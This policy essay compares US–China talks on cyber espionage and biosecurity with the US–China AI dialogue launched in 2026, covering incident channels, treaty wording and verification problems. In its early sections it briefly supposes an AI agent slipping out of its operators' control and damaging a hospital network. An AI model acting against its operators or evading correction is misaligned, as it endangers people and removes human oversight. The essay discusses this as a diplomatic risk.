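# What US–China Talks on Cybersecurity and Biosecurity Teach About Talks on AI Safety

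## The US–China AI talks and how to test an older lesson

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI). At a summit in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a standing dialogue about its dangers and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. American and Chinese officials, scholars and scientists had already spent years discussing intrusion into computer networks and work with dangerous pathogens, which can also cross borders easily and do great damage. Some of those talks produced agreements, and others lapsed or changed little. People who design or judge AI talks will hear the records on cybersecurity and biosecurity cited as proof of what works, and they need a way to tell which parts apply to AI.

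Diplomats classify such meetings by who takes part. In official talks (Track I), participants speak for their governments. Unofficial talks (Track II) bring together scholars, scientists or former officials, who cannot make commitments on a government's behalf. Talks that serving officials also join in a private capacity are usually called Track 1.5. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one such dialogue, says in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that it lets people try out ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That deniability also means no government has to act on what the participants conclude.

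A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, which is measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. A model becomes open-weight when its developer publishes its trained parameters, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run or alter it. Most of this technology is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool serves both peaceful and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Biologists face the same problem with methods for growing viruses.

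Suppose that a hospital network in one country fails, and investigators trace the traffic to an AI agent on rented servers in the other. Attribution means establishing who caused the incident and whether a government was responsible. The culprit might be an intelligence service or a criminal gang. There might also be no culprit, if the incident is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by aisafetychina, reports a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing that governments could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

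An incident channel addresses that fear. It is a standing contact through which one government warns or questions the other about a serious AI event. The channel is a type of confidence-building measure. These measures are modest steps, like notification or information exchange, that lower the risk of misreading without limiting anyone's capabilities. Promises that do limit capabilities raise the harder problem of verification, which means checking by agreed or independent means that the other side keeps its commitment.

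### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The longest-running AI talks between the two countries are unofficial. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. The two governments do not trust each other on these issues, and Edelman credits the dialogue's survival to mutual interest. His Brookings colleague Ryan Hass calls its progress "very jagged", with sudden improvements after meetings that seemed to go nowhere. Both men take part in the dialogue and have a stake in its reputation, and neither points to a government decision that came out of it.

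US and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the only such meeting under the Biden administration. Hass, who had left government years earlier, calls it "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. aisafetychina gives a more favorable account, crediting the meeting with the agreement later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after Geneva.

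President Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 ended the gap, at least on paper. China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental AI dialogue, but gave no details of its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He thought talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable.

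It took about eighteen weeks. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade consultations, a few days before President Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade agenda at some length, then adds one sentence saying that the teams also discussed AI. The date fits Hass's prediction that summer that officials would have to show some progress by September, because the presidents had known in May that they would meet again then.

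### One agreement, two texts

The state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* late on Friday night. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint the White House's points under its own partisan introduction, and *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, from the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak, gives the same account of the AI items. Beijing's version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh of eight.

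| | US text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such clause |

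The two texts match closely in substance, which is some progress since Geneva, where the sides did not even share an agenda. They also have the same omissions, including any definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, immediately noted that outsiders could not tell which events would be serious enough for the channel.

The dispute over the name could leave the two sides with different ideas of which incidents to report. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, and translators can handle the difference if both sides mean the same systems. But the US text applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without identifying them, and in ordinary technical usage superintelligence means a system far beyond human ability. An official who took the word in that sense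 would not report a fraud ring using a mid-sized open-weight model, while a Chinese counterpart reading "AI incidents" might expect a report. Beijing has also not adopted the term in its own statements. Trump told reporters in November that Xi likes it, but Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi referred to artificial intelligence in his Shenzhen remarks.

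### The session due in November

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments were already counting an earlier one. That must be the New York conversation of 20 September, which UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report on the dialogue's launch, calls the first AI dialogue, chaired by He and Bessent. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, the spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the competent department.

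Bessent described some of the US aims on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He added that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

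That summit, on 19 November, lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent reported afterwards that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails", though he had said in September that he was reluctant to add new ones. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the joint guardrails would contain or when anyone would negotiate them. Although two presidents can give instructions in an hour, they cannot compare methods for testing models, so none of this amounts to a session of the dialogue.

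The separate session had not met by 21 November. UDN reports that the two sides have confirmed it for 27 November and are preparing it as part of their trade consultations. No other outlet has given that date, and it was still uncertain whether the delegations would keep it. A meeting on the 27th would fit the Chinese wording exactly, and the American wording if read generously. Until it happens, the official AI talks of 2026 consist of part of one day in New York and whatever the presidents said to each other at three summits.

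### Testing a borrowed lesson

There has been so little AI diplomacy that people turn to historical comparisons. Berkowitz mentions that some already liken the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examines how such comparisons influenced the American leaders who decided in 1965 to fight in Vietnam. Those who saw Vietnam as a second Korean War drew from the comparison a diagnosis (aggression across a border), a sense of the stakes, and a forecast that American troops could succeed. Khong found that policymakers tended to choose analogies based on superficial similarities, and then kept them when colleagues pointed out the differences.

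In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May recommend listing the similarities and differences between past and present before acting on a historical comparison. One of their cases is the swine flu scare of 1976. After a soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. If officials had listed the differences first, they would have seen that the virus had not spread beyond the base.

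Lists have a weakness, though. Any two cases differ in a hundred ways, and most of the differences do not matter. What matters is whether the thing that produced the old result is there again. A lesson transfers when the condition that produced the earlier result is also present in AI, and one can check this in four steps:

1. State the earlier result: what happened, when, and on whose evidence.
2. Find what caused it.
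3. Name the condition which that cause needed in order to work.
4. Ask whether AI meets the condition.

Most of the uncertainty is in step 2, because governments rarely explain why they kept or broke an understanding, and two or three explanations often fit. When that happens, it is best to run the remaining steps for each explanation. If AI meets the condition under all of them, the lesson is fairly safe. If the answer depends on which explanation is right, a negotiator should treat the lesson as a guess.

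The red telephone is a convenient test case. Washington and Moscow opened this direct line, which was actually a teleprinter, in 1963. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. The result was that Moscow did not treat the flights as an American entry into the war.

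The message most likely worked because Johnson gave a prompt and accurate explanation and Kosygin believed it. This required a sender who knew what the aircraft were doing, as Johnson did because he commanded them, and a recipient willing to read the message. The second condition can fail even when the equipment is in place. The United States and China have had a defence telephone link since 2008, but in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said Beijing had declined its request for a call between the two defence ministers.

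The first condition is harder to meet for AI. Edelman points out in the Brookings podcast that AI is "a private sector invention", on which no state has a monopoly. A president who wanted to explain what an AI agent had done would first have to ask the company that ran it, and if the company had lost control of the agent, it might not know either. The lesson of 1967 therefore applies only partly to AI. A hotline lets a government pass on what it knows, so each government needs a quick way to learn what AI systems on its own territory have done before the line can help with an AI incident. The second condition is no easier to meet, since nothing about AI makes an angry government more likely to answer.

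A rival explanation for 1967 is that the Soviet leaders did not want to fight over the Middle East and might have let the aircraft pass without any message. If so, the line made no difference that day and there is no lesson to transfer. One episode is not enough to show which explanation is right.

### Why cyber and biosecurity

Most people first think of nuclear arms control as the comparison. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 2026, Edelman heard delegates ask for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. He grants that the idea has "great clarity", but it soon runs into a problem at step 4. Arms control treaties worked for weapons that states owned and could count, whereas frontier models are built by companies, and anyone can copy a published one.

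Cyber and biosecurity are more like AI in the ways that nuclear weapons are not. In all three fields, firms and universities hold much of the skill, and most of it is dual use. A criminal or an accident can cause harm as easily as a government can, so the victim has trouble telling who or what was responsible. Talks on cyber and biosecurity also involve the right parties, the United States and China. The record of nuclear limits is mainly American and Soviet, and China has never accepted a treaty with the United States that caps its arsenal. Trump pressed for three-way arms control talks with Russia and China in September. When the three leaders met in November, KJZZ reports, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

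The subjects overlap as well. Xiao and Edelman both name cyberattacks and biological weapons as areas where AI could strengthen non-state attackers. American and Chinese negotiators who take up those dangers will partly be returning to matters their predecessors argued over.

One drawback of this choice is that cyber and biosecurity offer few examples of limits that one side could verify. Someone who wants to know how inspectors might count chips in a data centre may still learn more from the nuclear record.

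Two fields and one pair of countries make a very small sample, and the two cases are not independent. The same disputes over trade and Taiwan, and the same pandemic, affected both the cyber talks and the biosecurity talks, so if both faltered in the same year, that may be one piece of evidence counted twice. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened without the talks. If intrusions fell after an agreement, the agreement may have caused the fall, or the intruders may have changed their methods for other reasons. A comparison this small cannot give the odds that the AI talks will succeed. It can refute sweeping claims, since one agreement between hostile governments shows that hostility does not rule out agreement, and it can suggest causes to look for in the AI case.

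## Learning from the cyber talks: what was agreed and what changed

In September 2015 China promised not to hack American companies for their trade secrets, which it had never admitted doing. Within a year, security firms were seeing far fewer Chinese intrusions, but by 2018 the US government was accusing China of breaking the promise. People cite this episode both for and against bargaining with Beijing, so it matters exactly what China promised and whether the promise had much to do with the fall in hacking.

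### Six years without movement

China proposed the first regular talks in 2009, hoping to answer growing American complaints about espionage. *Getting to Yes with China in Cyberspace*, a RAND Corporation study (Harold, Libicki and Cevallos 2016), counts nine unofficial sessions between December 2009 and February 2015. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, ran the Chinese side, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington ran the American side. So many officials joined over the years that the dialogue came closer to Track 1.5.

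Neither side changed its position much. The Americans complained about theft from companies. The Chinese replied that the United States dominated the internet and had little to complain about, since China's credit card and airline reservation systems were in America and its offices ran on Microsoft software. They would not discuss whether stealing for companies was worse than spying on governments, the distinction the Americans cared about most.

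Official talks followed in 2013, when the two governments set up a Cyber Working Group. That February, the security company Mandiant had linked a Chinese army unit to more than 100 intrusions in 20 sectors of the American economy. In June, President Obama made hacking the main topic of his first summit with President Xi. Just before the summit, Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the National Security Agency (NSA), flew to Hong Kong and began releasing documents about American spying, some of it on targets in China. Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a commentary calling the United States "the biggest villain in our age".

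The Chinese complaint had some merit. Harold and colleagues concede that no rule of international law makes commercial espionage less legitimate than ordinary espionage. American law does not distinguish between the two either. When the Justice Department indicted five Chinese officers on 19 May 2014 for hacking five companies and a trade union, it used a statute that applies equally to hacking the Pentagon.

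China walked out of the working group over the indictments and lost little by doing so. In May 2015 the RAND researchers interviewed officials, officers and academics in Beijing. One interviewee guessed that cyber ranked among America's top five concerns in the relationship but not among China's top ten. Almost none of the interviewees could name a concession that China wanted. They saw the talks mainly as a way to soothe American irritation.

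They also insisted that official talks could not resume while the indictments stood. One suggested that the United States should kneel and beg forgiveness, as the German chancellor Willy Brandt had done. Others, at think tanks linked to the government and the army, made the more practical suggestion of opening a new forum under a different name.

### A promise before a state visit

The pressure on Beijing grew during 2015. In April Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. In June the Office of Personnel Management, which holds the files of federal employees, disclosed a huge theft of records, and American officials blamed China. At the end of August *The Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, about a week before Xi was due in Washington,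 Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

Xi had already sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of talks. The two presidents announced an agreement on 25 September. Harold and colleagues, whose study was then going to press, admit that they had not predicted it and knew of no serious commentator who had.

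The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) lists the terms agreed besides the promise about trade secrets. Each government would promptly answer the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity and report back on its investigations. Ministers would meet by the end of the year and twice a year after that, and a hotline would handle problems with these requests. A separate group of senior experts would discuss norms for state behavior. As the Beijing think-tankers had guessed, the new body had a new name, and China took part although the five officers remained under indictment.

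The ministers kept roughly to the schedule, meeting in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016, and the experts met in May 2016. The Trump administration then moved the subject into a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue. The dialogue met once, in October 2017, and both sides reaffirmed their 2015 promise.

### What an accuser would have to prove

The promise is a single sentence, and every part of it narrows what counts as a breach.

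| Words of the promise | What an accuser must show | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| "neither country's government" | The intruder acted for the state | Criminals and "patriotic" hackers acting alone |
| "conduct or knowingly support" | Officials took part, or knew | Help that officials can say they never noticed |
| "cyber-enabled theft" | Someone took data through a network | Break-ins where no data visibly leaves; theft by employees |
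| "trade secrets or other confidential business information" | The data had commercial value | Personnel files and military plans |
| "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies | The thief's purpose | Theft from a company for defense or intelligence |

*Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant, describes an intrusion at an American technology firm between August 2015 and March 2016. A group that FireEye suspected was Chinese gathered data on navigation software into compressed files, probably to send them out of the firm's network.

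An American official would have to tie the group to the Chinese government before calling this a breach. FireEye thought the groups it tracked included army units, contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals, and it often could not tell how far the state directed them. Xi had prepared for an argument over who was responsible. The USC US-China Institute's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015) records Obama saying that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behavior of all 1.3 billion people in China, and that Obama completely understood.

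The official would then need evidence that the files had left the network, since the investigators had only seen the intruders preparing them for removal. The official would also have to establish the intent behind the theft. Navigation software can guide a missile as well as a delivery van, and FireEye says that it cannot classify such a theft without seeing what the thieves did with the data. Only someone watching the recipient in China would know how the data was used. An intelligence agency might know, but to prove it in public it would have to reveal how it found out.

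American prosecutors faced the first of these difficulties. In November 2017 they charged three men from a security firm in Guangzhou with hacking several companies, including Trimble, an American maker of positioning technology. The alleged theft from Trimble took place in January 2016, four months after the promise. Private analysts had linked the firm to China's Ministry of State Security, but the indictment did not allege that the state was behind the crime, and without state involvement the theft would not have broken China's promise.

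The word "intent" was deliberate. The United States wanted to keep spying for its own security, and the qualifier protected the NSA's spying as much as the Chinese army's. Harold and colleagues point out that a government could even keep spying on companies, as long as it did not pass the results to other companies. The theft of the federal personnel files, which had angered Washington most that summer, would not have broken the promise.

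The Chinese versions differed slightly, as they would for AI eleven years later. At the press conference, Xi said that neither government would engage in or knowingly support online theft of intellectual property, but he did not mention intent. A clause on technology trade in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) covers misappropriation by any method, but only as something states "should not" do. These differences mattered little in practice, because no text specified who would judge a breach. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in 2026, calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", since neither side trusts the other to rule on intent. Harold and colleagues think a working agreement would need a method of finding violations that both sides had approved in advance and that the guilty side would accept.

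### Counting the intrusions

Most of the public numbers come from one company, FireEye, which reviewed its own records from early 2013 to mid-2016. The records came from investigations for victims, networks it monitored for clients, and its security products. FireEye counted a compromise whenever an intruder entered a victim's network from outside. It found 262 compromises by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. American organizations suffered 182 of the compromises, and victims in 25 other countries or territories, including China, suffered the other 80.

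FireEye's monthly counts fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 percent drop in two years, and found security executives and government advisers who believed that China was keeping its pledge. The 90 percent figure also comes from FireEye, so it does not independently confirm the counts.

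FireEye noted that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes". But on Dark Reading's figures, more than half of the fall came after July 2015, and that later part was proportionally much steeper than the earlier part. Judging by the dates alone, the agreement could have had an effect.

The last few months probably look better than they were, though, because victims often take a long time to notice intruders. Mandiant's annual survey put the median delay in 2015 at 146 days, so a company looking back from June 2016 would have missed many of that spring's break-ins.

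A bigger problem with using the count to judge the promise is that FireEye included intrusions into both government and company networks, whatever their purpose. Most of what it counted may therefore have been spying that the promise allowed. FireEye's clients are also not a random sample of American businesses. But FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it has no commercial reason to invent a decline, which makes the overall direction believable.

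Some groups kept hacking despite the agreement. FireEye saw 13 of them break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States with the same tools. Another stopped attacking American organizations and turned to Taiwan, India and Japan, but still used hijacked servers in the United States. NDTV carried reports of a similar shift towards Russian and Ukrainian military targets, Indian political groups and the Mongolian mining industry. One of the researchers it quoted worked for Kaspersky, a Russian company with nothing to gain from an American diplomatic success.

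### Why the numbers fell

The indictments of May 2014 fit the start of the decline best, since the count peaked at more than 70 a month earlier. They also named individual officers, which no government had done before over commercial hacking. But none of the five officers was likely to face trial, and some American observers doubted at the time that the charges would change anything.

Xi was reorganizing the Chinese military over the same period. According to FireEye, his campaign against corruption targeted officers who used state resources for private ends, which could include hackers selling stolen files on the side. He took charge of a new internet security body in February 2014, and at the end of 2015 he moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. These changes could explain both halves of the decline, and would have caused at least some of it even without an agreement.

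The sanctions threat and the agreement can only account for the later half, and nobody can separate their effects, since China made the promise to avoid the sanctions. Harold and colleagues think Beijing may have given way because its economy looked shaky that summer. They also suggest that the leadership may have wanted an excuse to discipline freelance hackers, or that stolen secrets may have been proving less useful than expected. If the secrets were losing their value, China did not concede much by agreeing to stop stealing them.

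Better concealment would lower the number of detected break-ins without lowering the actual number. Recorded Future (2023), another security company, describes a long-term shift towards stealth by Chinese hackers, who hide behind networks of other people's machines and use software already on the victim's system instead of bringing in detectable tools. It suggests that military restructuring and public exposure are among the likely causes. As of 2016, FireEye had seen no coordinated change of methods, although one group replaced many of its tools after a report exposed a favorite in late 2014. That is some evidence against concealment as the main cause of the early decline, but FireEye could not count break-ins it failed to detect. FireEye also has an interest in crediting public exposure, which it lists as a cause of the decline, because its own subsidiary had published the most famous exposure.

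Most likely, the indictments and Xi's internal crackdown started the decline in Chinese hacking, and the threat of sanctions added to it for a while. The end of the decline probably looked steeper than it was because some intrusions had not yet been discovered. The agreement let China yield to the threat without losing face, but there is little sign that it restrained anyone once the threat had passed.

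By 2018 American officials thought that the restraint had ended. In March the US Trade Representative concluded, after an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, that China was conducting and supporting intrusions into American companies to obtain trade secrets. In November it reported that the practice continued. These findings are weaker evidence than the criminal charges that followed, because the office was building a case for tariffs and many of its detailed examples dated from before the 2015 commitment. In December prosecutors accused two men of working with the Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and so reach those firms' secrets. This time American officials said openly that China had violated the commitment.

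The officers charged in 2014 belonged to the Chinese army, while the accused in the main cases of 2018 had links to the Ministry of State Security. This supports a suggestion, which Harold and colleagues noted early on, that the ministry was taking over the army's commercial spying. The dip in spying that people credited to the agreement may partly have been a pause while the army handed the work to the ministry.

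The promise still had one lasting use. Britain obtained a similar pledge from China in October 2015, and the G20 countries endorsed the principle that November. When the United States accused China in 2018, it could cite a rule that China had accepted, which it could not have done in 2013.

### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The 2015 promise covered the theft of trade secrets, not the kinds of Chinese intrusion that have since alarmed Washington most. In May 2023, Microsoft described a group it called Volt Typhoon, which had broken into American infrastructure. The following February, US agencies said that the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a conflict. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) recounts that the general who ran both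 the NSA and US Cyber Command said such groups wanted options for disrupting foreign military intervention.

The agreement welcomed a set of voluntary norms from a United Nations expert group, one of which says that states should not deliberately damage critical infrastructure. But Volt Typhoon had not damaged anything, only put itself in a position to do so.

Salt Typhoon, a different group that became publicly known in the autumn of 2024, broke into at least nine American telephone and internet companies. It collected call records, listened to some calls, and reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. This was ordinary espionage on a vast scale, which both governments had chosen not to restrict.

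China denies involvement in both. Its national computer virus center claimed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, and that American agencies had made up the rest to win bigger budgets. China has also begun to copy American methods of public accusation. In April 2025 the police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents as wanted for cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games, and that October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps China's national time.

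Chinese officials may have been more forthcoming in private. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, they had linked the intrusions into American infrastructure to US support for Taiwan. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans in the room took them as an admission and a warning. The account rests on unnamed sources from one side. If it is accurate, US officials learned more about the purpose of Volt Typhoon from a closed official meeting than from years of public accusation.

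The ministerial cyber dialogue stopped in 2017, and neither government has announced a successor. The threat of US sanctions, which produced the 2015 agreement, has also weakened. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the Salt Typhoon hacks, to protect a trade truce.

The two countries might have tackled infrastructure earlier. In their Beijing interviews of May 2015, Harold and colleagues raised the idea of a mutual ban on attacking critical infrastructure or spying on it, since access gained for spying can also be used for sabotage. The Chinese interviewees were quite receptive, but they objected because they believed that the United States could catch China cheating and that China could not catch the United States. The researchers suggested that Washington might help China get better at attributing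 cyber intrusions, though they acknowledged that this would be politically risky. The September agreement did not include the ban.

### Lessons and their conditions

A threat can extract a promise when the other government loses little by giving up the practice, but the threat must stay credible after the signing for the promise to hold. China yielded in 2015 because it wanted to avoid sanctions and have a successful state visit, and because commercial hacking was either losing its value or embarrassing the leadership. The lesson is the same whether China yielded mainly because of pressure or because hacking had become less useful, since the concession was small either way. Neither government regards giving up its most capable AI models as a small concession, so in AI the lesson can apply only to marginal practices.

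Promises about purpose are almost impossible to check, because the accused government holds the evidence. The less famous half of the 2015 agreement, which covered requests for help, was better designed. Both governments would know if a request went unanswered for six weeks, and ministers had explicit instructions to review how promptly and how well each side had replied. This lesson applies to AI only if the promised act leaves a record that both governments hold. A reply to a question about an AI incident would leave such a record, but a pledge to develop a model only for peaceful purposes would not.

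Negotiators also tend to leave out whatever both governments want to keep using. In 2015 they left out espionage, which caused the worst disputes of the next decade. The infrastructure ban failed for a different reason, because one side expected to be worse than the other at catching violations. The first problem clearly applies to AI, which both countries' armed forces and intelligence services want. Whether one side would again expect to be worse at catching violations depends on how well each country can observe the other's AI systems, and the gap between them may be narrower than it was in cyber.

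Finally, a government that does not much want a dialogue will use it to register displeasure. China left the working group in 2014 because the talks mattered less to Beijing than to Washington. It came back when Xi needed a successful visit and a new name for the talks let him avoid appearing to back down. Such a dialogue depends on a leader who has a meeting coming up and a reason to want good news. The AI talks began this way, as Trump and Xi agreed to them in May 2026 when they were already expecting their next summit. The same was true of the cyber dialogue for a while, but it held its last session within a year of Obama leaving office.

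## Learning from the biosecurity talks: what scientists could and could not secure

The cyber talks advanced when a president wanted something from a summit, but contacts on biological risk depended more on scientists, who had their own reasons to meet. A virus that escapes from a laboratory in one country can reach the other within days, and the people who handle such viruses in Texas and in Wuhan face the same hazards. These scientists could keep talking when their governments barely did. But they could not bind those governments, which from 2020 increasingly decided which scientists could work together.

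### Academies and laboratories

In 2011 and 2012 the science and engineering academies of the United States, China and Britain held three symposia on synthetic biology, the design and building of new biological parts and organisms. They met in London, Shanghai and Washington to discuss the science, its uses and ways of regulating it. They then published a summary that committed nobody to anything. The main benefit was probably that the participants got to know one another. Three of the six academies later helped convene an international summit on human gene editing in 2015. The summit produced a norm that a Chinese scientist subsequently broke.

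Virologists from the United States and China also ran workshops on emerging infections and laboratory safety, including one in Wuhan in May 2017. Two leading figures were James Le Duc, who directed the high-containment laboratory in Galveston, Texas, and Yuan Zhiming, who was about to open China's first maximum-containment laboratory, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Galveston laboratory helped train the Wuhan staff. In 2018 the two men wrote in *Science* calling for a network of high-containment laboratories to improve safety.

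The contacts let Americans see inside the Wuhan laboratory, which no treaty did. US diplomats who visited it reported in January 2018 that it was short of trained technicians and that the Galveston connection might help ease the shortage. Nobody can say whether the training prevented any accidents, because neither country publishes a full record of them.

### A code that forbids nothing

The best-known product of these contacts is a code of conduct. China and Pakistan proposed one in 2016 to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, in a paper that Tianjin University had drafted. The InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide association of science academies, says its experts wrote the text in 2021 with colleagues from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University, taking comments from more than 20 countries. The work began that January with support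 from the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021).

The drafters had finished by July, while the same two governments were quarreling over whether COVID-19 had come from a Chinese laboratory. They finished quickly partly because the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines require so little. China's ambassador to the United Nations reproduced all ten in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021). Under the guidelines, scientists should obey the law, consider the risk of misuse at every stage of their research, and weigh benefit against harm when they publish. Institutions should set up oversight and train their staff. The guidelines prohibit no experiments and assign nobody to check compliance. The drafters also concentrated on deliberate misuse and mentioned accidental harm only in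 closing, as "equally important". Whether or not they planned it, this kept them away from the subject on which their governments were accusing each other.

The InterAcademy Partnership, which has more than 140 member academies, endorsed the guidelines as a body. Mackby and Katakam (2023), in *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*, write that more than 140 academies have adopted them, but this may be an overstatement, since the association's endorsement does not show that each academy changed its own rules.

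Supporters wanted the treaty's members to endorse the guidelines as well. Their model was the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons commissioned in 2015 and the main chemists' associations then worked into their training. This improved the training materials, but it is not evidence that any chemist behaved differently. At the convention's review conference in December 2022, the draft of 15 December encouraged members to use the guidelines. The final document a day later, which needed the consent of every delegation, left them out. Mackby and Katakam do not report who objected, but they do describe Russia's claims about laboratories in Ukraine as part of the reason the conference dropped a whole section of the draft.

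By August 2026 the United States no longer wanted the guidelines even mentioned. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a daily account of talks in Geneva, records that the American delegation proposed deleting the sentence about them. China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse", and that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go. CBW Events gives no American reason. The United States may have come to see the guidelines as China's. A senior Chinese diplomat had presented them in Geneva in 2021, and the South China Morning Post described them then as the result of an effort led by China and Pakistan. The American delegation could easily have seen praise for them as a favor to Beijing, although the State Department had supported the drafting.

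### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and China joined in 1984. It bans members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. Members are supposed to submit a yearly form about their laboratories, defense programs and disease outbreaks, and Mackby and Katakam report that only about half usually do. The treaty had a support staff of three until the 2022 conference agreed to add a fourth. In 2021, 54 governments contributed less than $100 each.

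A large breach went undetected under these arrangements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union signed the treaty and ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat, from 1973 to 1991. The program employed more than 50,000 people, and Western governments learned its scale only from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989.

International inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants, but biology is harder to inspect, partly because the facilities can be so small. In Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings observes that laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes other arms control more straightforward. Satellites can photograph a uranium enrichment plant, but a few people can grow bacteria in an ordinary room. Because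 microbes multiply, a government can also keep a vial in a freezer and grow a stockpile when it wants one.

Inspecting facilities would not settle much either. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) explains that the equipment and processes that make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell one kind of work from the other. For example, The Washington Times (2025) reports that US intelligence agencies suspect China of using research on seafood poisoning as a cover for weapons work on marine toxins. Honest researchers in that field would have to handle the toxins too, so even a thorough visit might not resolve the dispute, which is about purpose, as it was with the 2015 cyber promise.

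From 1995 to 2001, governments nevertheless negotiated a protocol under which members would have declared certain facilities, accepted visits to them, and faced an investigation if another member suspected a breach. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that the measures would "still permit a potential proliferator to conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues note that the United States also feared visitors would learn companies' proprietary information.

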